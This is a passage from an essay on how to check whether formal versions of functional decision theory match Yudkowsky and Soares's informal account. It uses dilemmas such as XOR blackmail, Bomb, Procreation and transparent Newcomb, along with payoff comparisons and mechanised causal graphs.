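In the hitchhiker's case, the answer depends only on whether the agent forgets her observation that she is in town. If she keeps it, she compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing, and she refuses. If she forgets it, she compares 999 with 0 and pays, because a driver who foresaw a refusal would have left her in the desert. (The figure of 1,000 requires a driver with at least a tiny chance of error. With a perfect driver, "in town and refusing" has probability zero, so she can't condition on it.) Cut-and-forget and forget-only therefore pass this check, while cut-only and plain conditioning fail it.

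*Operationalizing FDT* says openly that the operator must forget because we want the agent to pay in the hitchhiker problem. That is a sensible way to design a rule, but it means the hitchhiker can't also serve as a test of it. Transparent Newcomb has the same structure, so it adds almost no evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation (4) is better evidence that forgetting is faithful to the informal theory, because the agent in it doesn't condition on her observation. The match is only partial, though, since equation (4) conditions on no observations at all, while the two surviving operators erase only those downstream of the agent's decision.

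### Blackmail by letter and by proof

XOR blackmail is one of the few dilemmas on which EDT and FDT clearly disagree. "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

- There are no termites, and she will pay him 1,000 on receiving the letter.
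- There are termites, and she will not pay.

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means there are no termites and a loss of 1,000, while refusing means there are termites and a loss of 1,000,000.

An FDT agent refuses to pay. Her function's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. Call the probability of termites $p$. If her function returns "pay", she gets the letter only when the house is sound, and her expected loss is $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p)$. If it returns "refuse", she gets the letter only when the house is infested, and her expected loss is $1{,}000{,}000\,p$. Returning "pay" therefore raises her expected loss by $1{,}000\,(1-p)$.

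One can apply all four operators to the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for this case. Because the letter is downstream of the function's output, an agent refuses to pay if its operator discards the observation of the letter and pays if the operator retains it, even if the operator also cuts the incoming arrows.

| Operator | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | XOR blackmail, letter in hand |
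|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning | one-box | refuse | pay |
| Cut-only | one-box | refuse | pay |
| Forget-only | one-box | pay | refuse |
| Cut-and-forget | one-box | pay | refuse |
| FDT's published answer | one-box | pay | refuse |

The two surviving operators match FDT on every case in the table. To separate them, *Operationalizing FDT* replaces the letter with a proof. Early in life, before she had heard of updatelessness, an agent proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money has no physical or logical influence on whether she dies, and she must decide whether to burn it.

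With the forget-only operator, she burns the money. The arrows into her decision are intact, so supposing that she burns the money changes her beliefs about whatever lies upstream of the decision and, through the proof, raises her estimated chance of surviving. With cut-and-forget, the same supposition doesn't change her beliefs about what lies upstream. Her chance of dying is the same either way, so she keeps the $10.

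This result depends on how the modeler draws the proof. If the modeler made "exactly one of these will happen" a separate node, with arrows running into it from the burning and the dying, that node would be downstream of the agent's decision. Both operators would then erase it, and neither agent would burn the money.

If we accept the intended graph, cut-and-forget fits the written theory better, because whether the agent dies doesn't depend on her function's output, and the "only" half of Yudkowsky and Soares's condition requires holding such things fixed. *Operationalizing FDT* adopts cut-and-forget in its best-guess formulation but lets readers who prefer forget-only use that instead. The paper is asking which rule is correct, and that is less clear. Someone with strong evidential intuitions might burn the money. Forget-only also seems likelier to support evidential cooperation in large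 worlds, the idea that an agent should cooperate with distant strangers because her cooperating is evidence that they will too. The situation may also be impossible, since an agent who never updates on observations would have trouble proving such a statement unless burning the money really did affect whether she dies.

### Logical counterfactual mugging

The logical version of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin toss with a mathematical fact that the agent can't work out at first, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. Suppose the predictor asks the agent for 100 if the digit is odd, and gives her 10,000 if it is even and he predicts that she would have paid. Before she works out the digit, the expected value of being an agent who pays is $0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$. Once she learns that it is odd, paying just costs her 100.

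An agent with the cut-and-forget operator refuses. The digit isn't downstream of her decision, so the operator doesn't erase it. To make her pay, *Operationalizing FDT* would have to add a separate commitment that she should act in the way she would have wanted to bind herself to before she knew the digit.

The ordinary coin doesn't depend on her decision either, but in that version she should still pay, because the post's second rule is never to update on observations. This rule is meant to give the wanted answer in a different problem, Sleeping Beauty. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. If Beauty treats being awake as evidence, she doubles the odds of tails to 2:1. If she also credits her decision with the bets she makes on both wakings, she doubles them again and accepts bets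 at 4:1, although she would break even at 2:1. She avoids this double counting if she doesn't update on being awake. But under the post's rules, an agent can still update, at least to some extent, on logical arguments, and a calculation of a digit of pi is a logical argument.

It is hard to say whether refusing counts against the formalization's fidelity, because Yudkowsky and Soares give no answer for logical counterfactual mugging and equation (4) can yield either paying or refusing, depending on where the modeler puts the digit. The agent pays if the digit is part of the observation $x$, since she then doesn't condition on it, but refuses if her probability distribution $P$ already includes it. *Operationalizing FDT* points out that its rule is no worse here than CDT or EDT, though less attractive than a theory that needed no added commitments would be.

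### The smoking lesion as a test

The smoking lesion seems like the natural test of whether a formalization ignores mere correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an FDT agent smokes. If $p$ is her probability of having the lesion, $p$ stays the same whichever output she supposes, and smoking comes out ahead by $1{,}000\,p$, the value of smoking multiplied by the chance that the function she is setting controls her act.

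They nevertheless call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", say they include it only for its historical significance, and advise philosophers to abandon it. Their treatment suggests why it is a poor test. For the EDT and CDT agents, they could turn Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion just by renaming the variables. For the FDT agent, they had to draw a new graph with no arrow from her function to the cancer, and she smokes because that arrow is missing.

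*Operationalizing FDT* gives no verdict on the smoking lesion. It calls the case "extremely confusing" and takes no position on whether an agent with reasonable beliefs could be in it, whether EDT would have her smoke, or whether EDT is definite enough to have an answer. The formalization therefore has no result on a dilemma that the FDT paper answers. This gap matters less because XOR blackmail tests much the same thing. Soares and Levinstein chose it over the smoking lesion because the agent doesn't have to be unsure of her own desires, and because the tickle defense doesn't stop an EDT agent from paying.

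The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to repair the lesion example instead. In his version, the lesion affects which decision rule people use but not what they want. In his story, everyone at first wrongly believed that smoking and cancer were correlated though neither caused the other. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some people smoked and others didn't. Later research found that there really was a correlation, and a randomized trial showed that smoking didn't cause the cancer. Interviews found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in what they believed or wanted. The remaining explanation is that some people have a lesion that causes cancer and also inclines them toward decision rules, such as CDT, that tell them to smoke.

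Two philosophers had already argued that a lesion couldn't cause smoking by affecting which decision rule people use. Arif Ahmed argued that a lesion that causes smoking must also cause it among people who have never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion can't be working through their choice of rule. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this assumes everyone has already found the right theory, but people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, and many of them must be wrong.

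In Neal's version, the agent has no craving that would reveal whether she has the lesion, so the tickle defense seems to fail and EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't smoke. It also seems to imply that she should pay a small fee to find out whether she has the lesion, even though she would then smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational. He thinks an FDT agent should smoke in both versions, since changing her function's output doesn't change the lesion, and what others who share her function do makes no difference to her.

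That seems right as a reading of FDT, but the repaired case has its own limitation. Equation (4) is for an agent who can identify the function she is running, and who therefore already knows which rule she follows. An EDT agent with the same self-knowledge would again have a tickle, because she would have learned whatever she could infer about the lesion from her rule before deciding whether to smoke. Neal's case therefore separates the theories most cleanly for agents who are unsure of their own rule, and the written theory barely covers such agents.

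### When different rules give the same answers

No list of verdicts can single out one rule. A lookup table of FDT's published answers would pass every test but give no answer in a new case. Serious rivals such as forget-only and cut-and-forget are more worrying, because they recommend the same acts in the standard dilemmas but different acts in blackmail by proof.

Checking a formal theory on more dilemmas helps only if they differ in structure. *Operationalizing FDT* describes one in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. If at least two press, the agent gets $1,000, and each press costs her $1. An FDT agent treats the three presses as one decision worth $997. A CDT agent who expects her other copies to do nothing expects only to lose $1 by pressing, because her press alone can't bring the count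 to two. This is the twin prisoner's dilemma with one more twin. The post concedes that its cases against CDT are correlated, in that anyone unmoved by one is more likely to be unmoved by the rest. They are also correlated as tests, since a rule that cooperates with one twin will almost certainly press the button, so its second success is only weak evidence that it matches the informal theory.

The two main papers on FDT reach the same answer to XOR blackmail through different calculations. Soares and Levinstein have the FDT agent reason that if there are termites and she pays, she will lose "a million and a thousand dollars". But the predictor doesn't send the letter to a payer whose house is infested, so she would never be asked for the thousand and would lose only the million. A CDT agent would calculate the larger figure, because she holds the letter fixed while she imagines paying. Refusing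 comes out ahead in both calculations, so a formalizer who compared only the answers would miss the difference.

### When the encoding decides the answer

A formalizer who gets an unwanted answer can often get the wanted one by modeling the problem differently. This is sometimes legitimate, because the stories leave out details. For example, Neal argues that a realistic predictor in Newcomb's problem would have no model of the agent. She would sort people into categories by ordinary facts such as age or grades, look up how often people in each category take one box, and predict accordingly. Suppose she is right 80% of the time. If her prediction depends on the agent's function, one-boxing is worth 800,000 and two-boxing 201,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

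Neal isn't sure which of these FDT implies. The predictor doesn't compute the agent's function, which suggests two-boxing. But the prediction relies on statistics from earlier participants, and an FDT agent might imagine their choices changing along with her own. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". It is closer to the case of the two calculators than his description suggests, because an earlier participant who ran the agent's function would have chosen as she does. The more such participants there are in the data, the more strongly the prediction would depend on her, but the story doesn't specify how many there are. Two people could both formalize FDT faithfully, assume different numbers, and get opposite answers.

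Soares and Levinstein discuss Murder Lesion, a case they describe as an alleged counterexample to FDT. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, not shooting is worth 0, and shooting and missing is worth −30. One person in five has a lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoots, and they always hit.

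FDT gets this case right, they maintain, "when correctly spelled out". But one can spell it out in at least two ways, both of which hold the lesion fixed when the agent's output changes. In the simpler graph, her function's output settles whether she shoots. Shooting is then worth

$$0.2 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times 10 = 2$$

and she should shoot. In the other graph, the lesion affects whether she can go through with a decision to shoot, and the frequencies in the story are her chances of doing so. Deciding to shoot is then worth

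$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 10 = -4$$

and she should hold her fire. The "all and only" condition doesn't favor either graph.

In a similar case, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she suspects that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein write that there are "a variety of options" for modeling this case under FDT. They prefer a graph in which the agent's algorithm determines whether she is a psychopath, and on that graph she doesn't press the button. They acknowledge another graph in which her algorithm doesn't determine whether she is a psychopath, and psychopathy partly controls her actions. A match with a published answer is therefore better evidence if the formalizer chose the graph before running the rule, or took it from someone with no stake in the result.

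A commenter on *Operationalizing FDT* objected to testing decision theories by their verdicts on dilemmas. The post says that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", but its appendix goes through dilemmas by considering which answers seem right. The commenter asked why, if the reasons matter, one wouldn't start with what it means for a decision to have good consequences, and whether the relevant notion is causal, evidential or something else. The commenter anticipated the reply that intuitive answers are evidence about the right reasons, but didn't accept it.

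This is a serious objection to using verdicts to decide which theory is correct, since our intuitions may have nothing to do with what makes a choice rational. It is a weaker objection to using them to check whether a formal version matches the informal theory. Yudkowsky and Soares stated their reason, so a formalizer can compare it with what her rule has the agent imagine. They make such a comparison for XOR blackmail, where the CDT agent and the FDT agent both refuse to pay. The CDT agent believes that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the house would still have been infested, which means that a predictor she knows to be infallible would have made a mistake. The FDT agent believes that if she had paid, the letter would never have come.

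## Checking whether the agent does as well as promised

A formalizer can also test her rule by building an agent that follows it, running the agent through a dilemma, and comparing its average payoff with those of CDT and EDT agents. In transparent Newcomb, an agent who would one-box on seeing the full box averages 990,010, compared with 11,000 for an agent who would two-box. If a supposed FDT agent averages only 11,000, the formalizer has probably missed something.

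This check matters because Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its agents get higher payoffs. They also argue from precommitment and from the value of information, but they write that "utility has primacy" and that the argument from utility gives the other two their force. They think even a causal decision theorist should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life.

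But comparing payoffs requires deciding which dilemmas count and when to start counting. The philosopher William MacAskill complains in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle this. He says they sometimes mean what FDT agents earn in general, sometimes the average from facing one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes what an agent would have earned had she observed something else. The choice can change which theory does best. MacAskill gives the example of a world where people burn functional decision theorists at the stake, in which he would hope that his daughter followed some other theory.

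### Fair problems

No decision theory does best in every problem. For example, if a mind reader gives $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, an FDT agent cannot get the money. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, which they informally define as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to whether the agent will one-box, not to how she reaches that choice. They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival.

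A footnote in their paper shows why the definition is hard to make precise. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares find this intuitively unfair and would rather compare the FDT agent with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. So when a formalized agent loses, the person who formalized it can always question whether the dilemma was fair.

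In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to the words "depends on". If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often outperform FDT, and defenders of EDT will call that the right standard. If it is subjunctive, defenders of CDT will accept the standard but deny that Newcomb's problem meets it, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

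He seems right that fairness can't serve as neutral evidence for FDT. But his objection matters less when checking whether she has captured Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. That check can use their own standard, whether or not they tailored it to their theory, wherever they made it clear enough to apply.

Some comparisons also depend less on the standard used. In Death in Damascus, Death has perfectly predicted where an agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. Survival is worth 1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus because fleeing would only waste money. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever city she expects to choose, the other looks safer. Under a procedure that the philosopher James Joyce endorses, she ends up fleeing with probability 49.95%, using a source of randomness that Death can foresee.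 She dies anyway and wastes 499.50 on average. She would also refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave her an even chance of escaping. The comparison is the same whether one starts counting payoffs before or after she meets Death, because the meeting doesn't depend on what she would do.

### Procreation

Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. An agent is deciding whether to have a child. He knows a child would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against procreating, there is a significant chance that the agent would never have existed, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent therefore has the child. A CDT agent takes his own existence as given, stays childless, and has a much better life.

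In January 2019, a commenter called artifax replied that nearly all the cases in Schwarz's post where FDT does worse are logically impossible. If a blackmailer never errs, she never blackmails an agent who would refuse to pay, so no FDT agent ever has to refuse. In Procreation, if each father is certain to decide as his son does, the same reasoning applies to the grandfather and every generation before him. The commenter concluded that the assumptions contradict one another, and that no designer will ever have to choose a decision theory for an agent in that position. If predictors can err, the bad cases become possible but remain less likely than the good ones, so FDT still does better overall. The commenter excepted environments that punish agents just for using FDT, but said that no decision theory could solve those.

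Schwarz replied two days later that he had meant the cases to involve some chance of error, so they were not impossible. He agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thought it a somewhat better test to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He said selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he admitted he couldn't prove it was the better test. He saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

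There is such a sense if we count people who never come to exist. Suppose a childless life is worth 100, a miserable one 90, and never existing 0. Suppose also that the agent would have had only an 80% chance of existing if FDT had recommended against procreating, and would certainly have existed otherwise. Among the living, CDT agents score 100 and FDT agents 90. If we also count people who never exist, the average is 80 if FDT recommends against procreating and 90 if it recommends in favor. Schwarz may reject the second way of counting, but his story gives it some support, since his agent cares a great deal about existing.

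Yudkowsky and Soares could try to exclude Procreation as unfair because the agent's payoff depends on what his father did. But the agent's payoff in the twin prisoner's dilemma depends on what her twin does, so excluding Procreation on those grounds would risk excluding a case they present as one of FDT's successes.

### Before and after the bomb

The underlying disagreement between Schwarz and his commenter was about when to start counting utility. In comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski says explicitly that one should judge a decision theory by the utility its followers can expect under the probabilities that define the problem, before they observe anything. He calls this *prior-optimality*, and he takes the claim that FDT "does better" to mean that its followers choose the acts that are best by this standard.

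Bomb is a severe test of the idea. In MacAskill's version, the left box is free to take but holds a live bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death, while the right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, is long dead. She simulated the agent to make her prediction, and wrote in a note that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so the agent can't be choosing to protect her reputation.

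Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing $10 billion, and suppose that the simulation also saw a bomb in Left. An agent who would take Left on seeing the bomb will almost certainly never see it, because the predictor will foresee this and leave the box empty. Her expected loss is

$$10^{-24} \times 10^{10} = 10^{-14}$$

dollars. An agent who would take Right will almost certainly see the bomb and pay $100. Judged by the prior, taking Left is better unless burning is worse than losing about $10^{26}$ dollars.

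| When counting starts | Loss if she would take Left on seeing the bomb | Loss if she would take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $10^{-14}$ dollars on average | almost exactly $100 on average |
| After she has seen the bomb | $10 billion | $100 |

MacAskill thinks only the second row is relevant to her choice. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action will bring her should take the action that brings her the most. One might object that a good Bayesian is never certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that whatever an agent counts as evidence has probability one for her, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

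FDT agents also violate Guaranteed Payoffs when they leave $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb and when they pay the driver after reaching the city. A formal version that satisfied the principle would contradict FDT's published answers to both problems, so a faithful version should violate it.

Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favor, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. He also thinks that a decision problem should come with a definite procedure for getting agents into it, which he calls its "construction". In Bomb, the construction includes the prediction and its error rate. If the problem specified only that one box kills and the other costs $100, it would be a different problem, and an FDT agent would take Right.

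Demski suggests stating the standard within ordinary game theory, using a tree of chance events and choices for a single player. The best plan is the one with the highest expected utility from the start of the tree. It doesn't also have to be best from every later point, which is the requirement that leads to taking Right. According to Demski, these trees can't represent unfair problems, so nobody has to define fairness separately. He acknowledges that they leave out both multiplayer problems and uncertainty about mathematics. This is a serious gap when checking FDT, because an agent could get a perfect score on every such tree without showing that she can suppose a different output for her own function.

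### The sandwich

MacAskill saw Demski's proposal in a comment on his draft and objected to it in the published version. He imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. He used to think he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He says avocado is the better choice by his prior, and he takes FDT to agree, but he thinks he should obviously have the hummus.

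Demski replies that prior-optimality applies to policies, and a policy can respond to information. Suppose MacAskill originally gave avocado a 70% chance of being his favorite, and the sandwich he likes better is worth 10 and the other 6. "Have avocado whatever the tasting shows" has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 = 8.8$ under the prior. "Have whichever tastes better" is worth 10. The second policy is therefore better under the prior, and following it means having the hummus. Choosing the best policy gives the same result here as updating on the evidence, but in Bomb it doesn't, because what the agent would do on seeing the bomb affects whether she sees it.

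Under equation (4), the agent also chooses hummus, even though she chooses single actions. Her function has a separate output for "I prefer hummus", which affects her lunch only if she finds that she prefers hummus. Choosing avocado in that case would lower her expected utility without benefiting her in any other case. MacAskill was therefore mistaken about what the theory as written implies, though a formalizer could easily make the same mistake by having the agent ignore her observations.

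### Favoring the copy one happens to be

Dai, also commenting on the critique, thinks that a version of the Bomb argument does work, at least for humans. He first points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left. An agent who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake, and by UDT, as by common sense, she should take Right.

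If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent looking at one can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares especially about whichever of the two she is, she might reason that she should take Right, because Left will burn her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she has nothing at stake, since she will vanish as soon as she chooses. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranges over whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". Dai says that UDT in effect forces an agent to be altruistic toward her copies, and he presumes that the same holds for FDT.

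Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person of this kind would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she hadn't bound herself, and he didn't know how to reply unless such values are somehow mistaken. He saw less of a problem for AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to build one with such values. A prior-optimal score for Bomb therefore depends on assumptions about what the agent values, as well as about the point from which outcomes are counted.

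### Imposing a theory on everyone

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He takes the position of a policy-maker who wants to know which theory to promote, perhaps through education or regulation. He scores a theory $d$ by $E(U(d))$, the average utility in the population if an intervention made everyone follow $d$.

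To calculate it, he represents each problem as a set of equations that determine every variable from its causes and some random factors. One variable stands for the theory an agent follows and another for her beliefs, so he can keep what she expects separate from what actually happens. In Newcomb's problem, with a small sum $x$ and a large sum $z$, the score is

$$E(U(d)) = x\,p_d(\text{two-boxes}) + z\,\big(1 - p_d(\text{predicted to two-box})\big)$$

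where $p_d$ is the probability when everyone follows $d$. Let $\Delta$ be how much more often the predictor expects two-boxing when everyone follows CDT than when everyone follows EDT. CDT then gets the higher score exactly when $\Delta < x/z$.

With the usual payoffs, that threshold is 0.001. If the predictor is 99% accurate under either theory, $\Delta$ is 0.98, and EDT scores 990,000 to CDT's 11,000. If she relies only on things that a change of theory wouldn't affect, such as age and sex, $\Delta$ is 0 and CDT scores 1,000 more. If we accept Sjölander's score, his result makes the dispute about rationality a factual question about the predictor.

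Sjölander compares CDT and EDT with his own "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximizes her own utility rather than a population average. He doesn't score FDT, but he assumes that if two theories prescribe the same act for everyone, the predictor treats their followers alike. Under that assumption, a version of FDT that one-boxes gets the same score as EDT, so the score can't show that a formalization is FDT rather than EDT.

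The same assumption nearly makes Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of fairness precise, since it requires the predictor to respond to what people do rather than how they decide. Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is optimal when agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to. The second condition is stricter than the earlier assumption, and Newcomb's problem violates it whenever the agent's theory influences the prediction. A causal decision theorist could define fairness by that condition and so exclude the problem, much as Schwarz said she would. Sjölander also assumes that agents act independently of one another, which excludes the twin prisoner's dilemma.

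### An evolutionary contest

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had simulated agents compete. His main game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect. The agents who always defect stand in for CDT. Before choosing, each player sees a signal of her opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. In each generation, the program pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, removes 1%, and reassigns 0.1% to a random type. High earners are more likely to be copied, and low earners are more likely to be removed.

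The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate when the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise. In the first generation they can expect 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators, and they go on to take over the population. When the signals are 60% accurate or worse, they always defect and do no better than CDT agents. They begin to win at around 65% accuracy. They also win when CDT agents start as a large majority, but only if there are mutations.

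In transparent Newcomb, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spreads in the simulation, as expected. Schwarz had already granted that FDT agents often do better on a population average. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't give him a reason to accept that average as the test.

It is harder to tell whether Topper simulated FDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, his FDT agent first updates on the signal she received, then works out what would happen if her function returned "cooperate" for that signal. An agent following equation (4) wouldn't condition on the signal, so she would also count games in which her opponent reads "FDT" and cooperates while she misreads him and defects, which earns her 10. If there are equal numbers of each type and FDT agents defect on the other two signals, Topper's agent cooperates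 only when signals are more than about 71% accurate, while the equation (4) agent cooperates once they are more than 50% accurate.

At 60%, cooperating on the "FDT" signal would raise an FDT agent's average from 6.0 to 6.2. It would raise a CDT agent's average from 6.0 to 6.4, because FDT agents would sometimes mistake her for an FDT agent. The more faithful agent would earn more than she could by always defecting, but CDT agents would still outbreed her, at least at first. Equation (4) only requires an agent to do as well as she can, which isn't enough for evolution to favor her if her rivals do better.

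Topper's third game is a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. With equal numbers of random, CDT and FDT players, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. But Topper programmed each CDT agent to leave other CDT agents out of her forecast, which CDT doesn't require. Under CDT, her guess has no influence on theirs, but she can still predict what they will guess. If she included them, both types would guess 20, which would be exactly right. Topper himself calls the CDT agents' behavior "perhaps rather shallow".

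### A reason to believe FDT, or part of what it means

An agent can do well without following FDT. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent with enough pride would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay her, and that a CDT agent who cared about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own would stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma. Both get the benefits that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT. They still follow CDT but have different desires from the agents usually imagined in these cases. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a formal version is faithful to the informal theory.

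Whether a low score rules out a formalization is less clear. Equation (4) specifies which output the agent should vary and how to compare the results, but it doesn't require the agent to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite FDT's success as the reason they believe in the theory. If FDT were defined partly as doing best in fair problems, the claim that its agents do best in them would be true by definition and would give nobody a reason to adopt FDT. Performance is better understood as evidence for the theory, so a faithful formalization might perform badly.

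But the definition is incomplete, and people can reasonably use performance to guide how they complete it. Demski treats some cases in which FDT seems to choose badly as further requirements on logical counterfactuals, not as objections to the project. Similarly, changing equation (4) to range over policies, so that the copies in the red and blue rooms can coordinate, follows its authors' stated preference. Changing it so that the agent takes Right in Bomb might well improve on FDT, but the result would no longer be a formalization of FDT.

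## Checking what varies with the decision

Besides a rule's verdicts and payoffs, a formalizer can check the scenarios the rule has the agent compare. Yudkowsky and Soares require these scenarios to differ in all and only the things that depend on the agent's function. So for each option, we can list what changes and what stays the same, then compare that list with what the informal theory requires. This can expose a rule that reaches the correct verdict by changing the wrong things.

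MacDermott and colleagues provide a good tool for this check, because they draw CDT, EDT and FDT on the same kind of graph.

### Mechanised causal graphs

An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has a node $D$ for the agent's decision, a node $P$ for the prediction and a node $U$ for her utility. In a *mechanised* causal graph, these are the object-level variables, and each has one extra parent, its mechanism, which is written with a tilde. The mechanism's value fixes how the object-level variable responds to its other parents. If a switch controls a lamp, for example, the lamp's mechanism is the wiring, and its value fixes whether the lamp lights when the switch is up or when it is down.

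The mechanism of a decision, $\tilde{D}$, is the agent's decision rule. In a dilemma with only one decision, this is her whole policy, so "if full, take one box; if empty, take both" is one possible value of $\tilde{D}$.

The extra layer is useful because a predictor studies how an agent is disposed to respond. In the mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from $\tilde{D}$ to the predictor's mechanism $\tilde{P}$, which explains why the prediction tends to match the decision. Under FDT, the agent picks the rule $\tilde{d}$ that maximizes

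$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})\,]$$

Setting $\tilde{D}$ changes the agent's utility through both her decision and the prediction. A CDT agent sets $D$ instead, which changes her utility only through her decision.

### Transparent Newcomb needs only updatelessness

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees whether the second box is full before she chooses, so the graph has a further arrow from $P$ to $D$. There are four deterministic rules. With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual prizes, their expected payoffs are:

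| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | two-box | 990,010 |
| one-box | one-box | 990,000 |
| two-box | two-box | 11,000 |
| two-box | one-box | 10,010 |

The FDT agent adopts the rule in the top row, so when she sees a full box she takes it alone. Her calculation differs from a CDT agent's in that she sets her rule instead of her act and doesn't condition on what she sees. MacDermott and colleagues point out that she needs both changes. If she sets her rule but conditions on "full", or ignores the observation but sets only her act, she takes both boxes.

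None of this requires logical counterfactuals. The predictor examined the agent's physical dispositions before filling the box, so an ordinary causal graph already has an arrow from $\tilde{D}$ to $\tilde{P}$. An updateless version of CDT, which sets the rule on that graph and conditions on nothing, therefore one-boxes too. So a formalizer whose agent one-boxes in transparent Newcomb may have made no progress on how to suppose that a function has a different output. A strict causal decision theorist might object to updateless CDT because an agent who is already looking at the boxes can no longer change the disposition that the predictor examined, but that objection doesn't affect what the comparison shows.

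The graphs also help to catch badly stated dilemmas. In some versions of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box. These versions don't specify whether the prediction is about what the agent does on seeing a full box or an empty one. An agent who one-boxes only when the box is empty would falsify every prediction, which contradicts the predictor's stated accuracy. On a graph, this version needs arrows both from $D$ to $P$ and from $P$ to $D$, but a causal graph can't contain a loop. The problem disappears if the prediction depends on the agent's rule, for example on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Without this check, a formalizer might attribute the contradiction to the agent's rule rather than to the problem's description.

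### The twins need logical causation

The agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma sees nothing that could affect the answer before she chooses, so updatelessness makes no difference. The answer depends on what it means to intervene on her rule. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, she and her twin run identical source code, which compiles into the same policy on both machines.

On a physical reading, intervening on her rule means changing what the code compiled into on her own machine. The code is a common cause of both rules, and the intervention cuts the arrow from the code to her rule. Her twin's rule stays the same, so she should defect. On a logical reading, intervening means supposing that the code compiles differently wherever anyone compiles it. Her twin's rule is then downstream of hers, so she should cooperate.

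Updateless CDT and FDT use the same formula in this case but give opposite answers, only because of the arrow between the two rules.

By combining the two choices, whether to update and what kind of dependence to use, MacDermott and colleagues get six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
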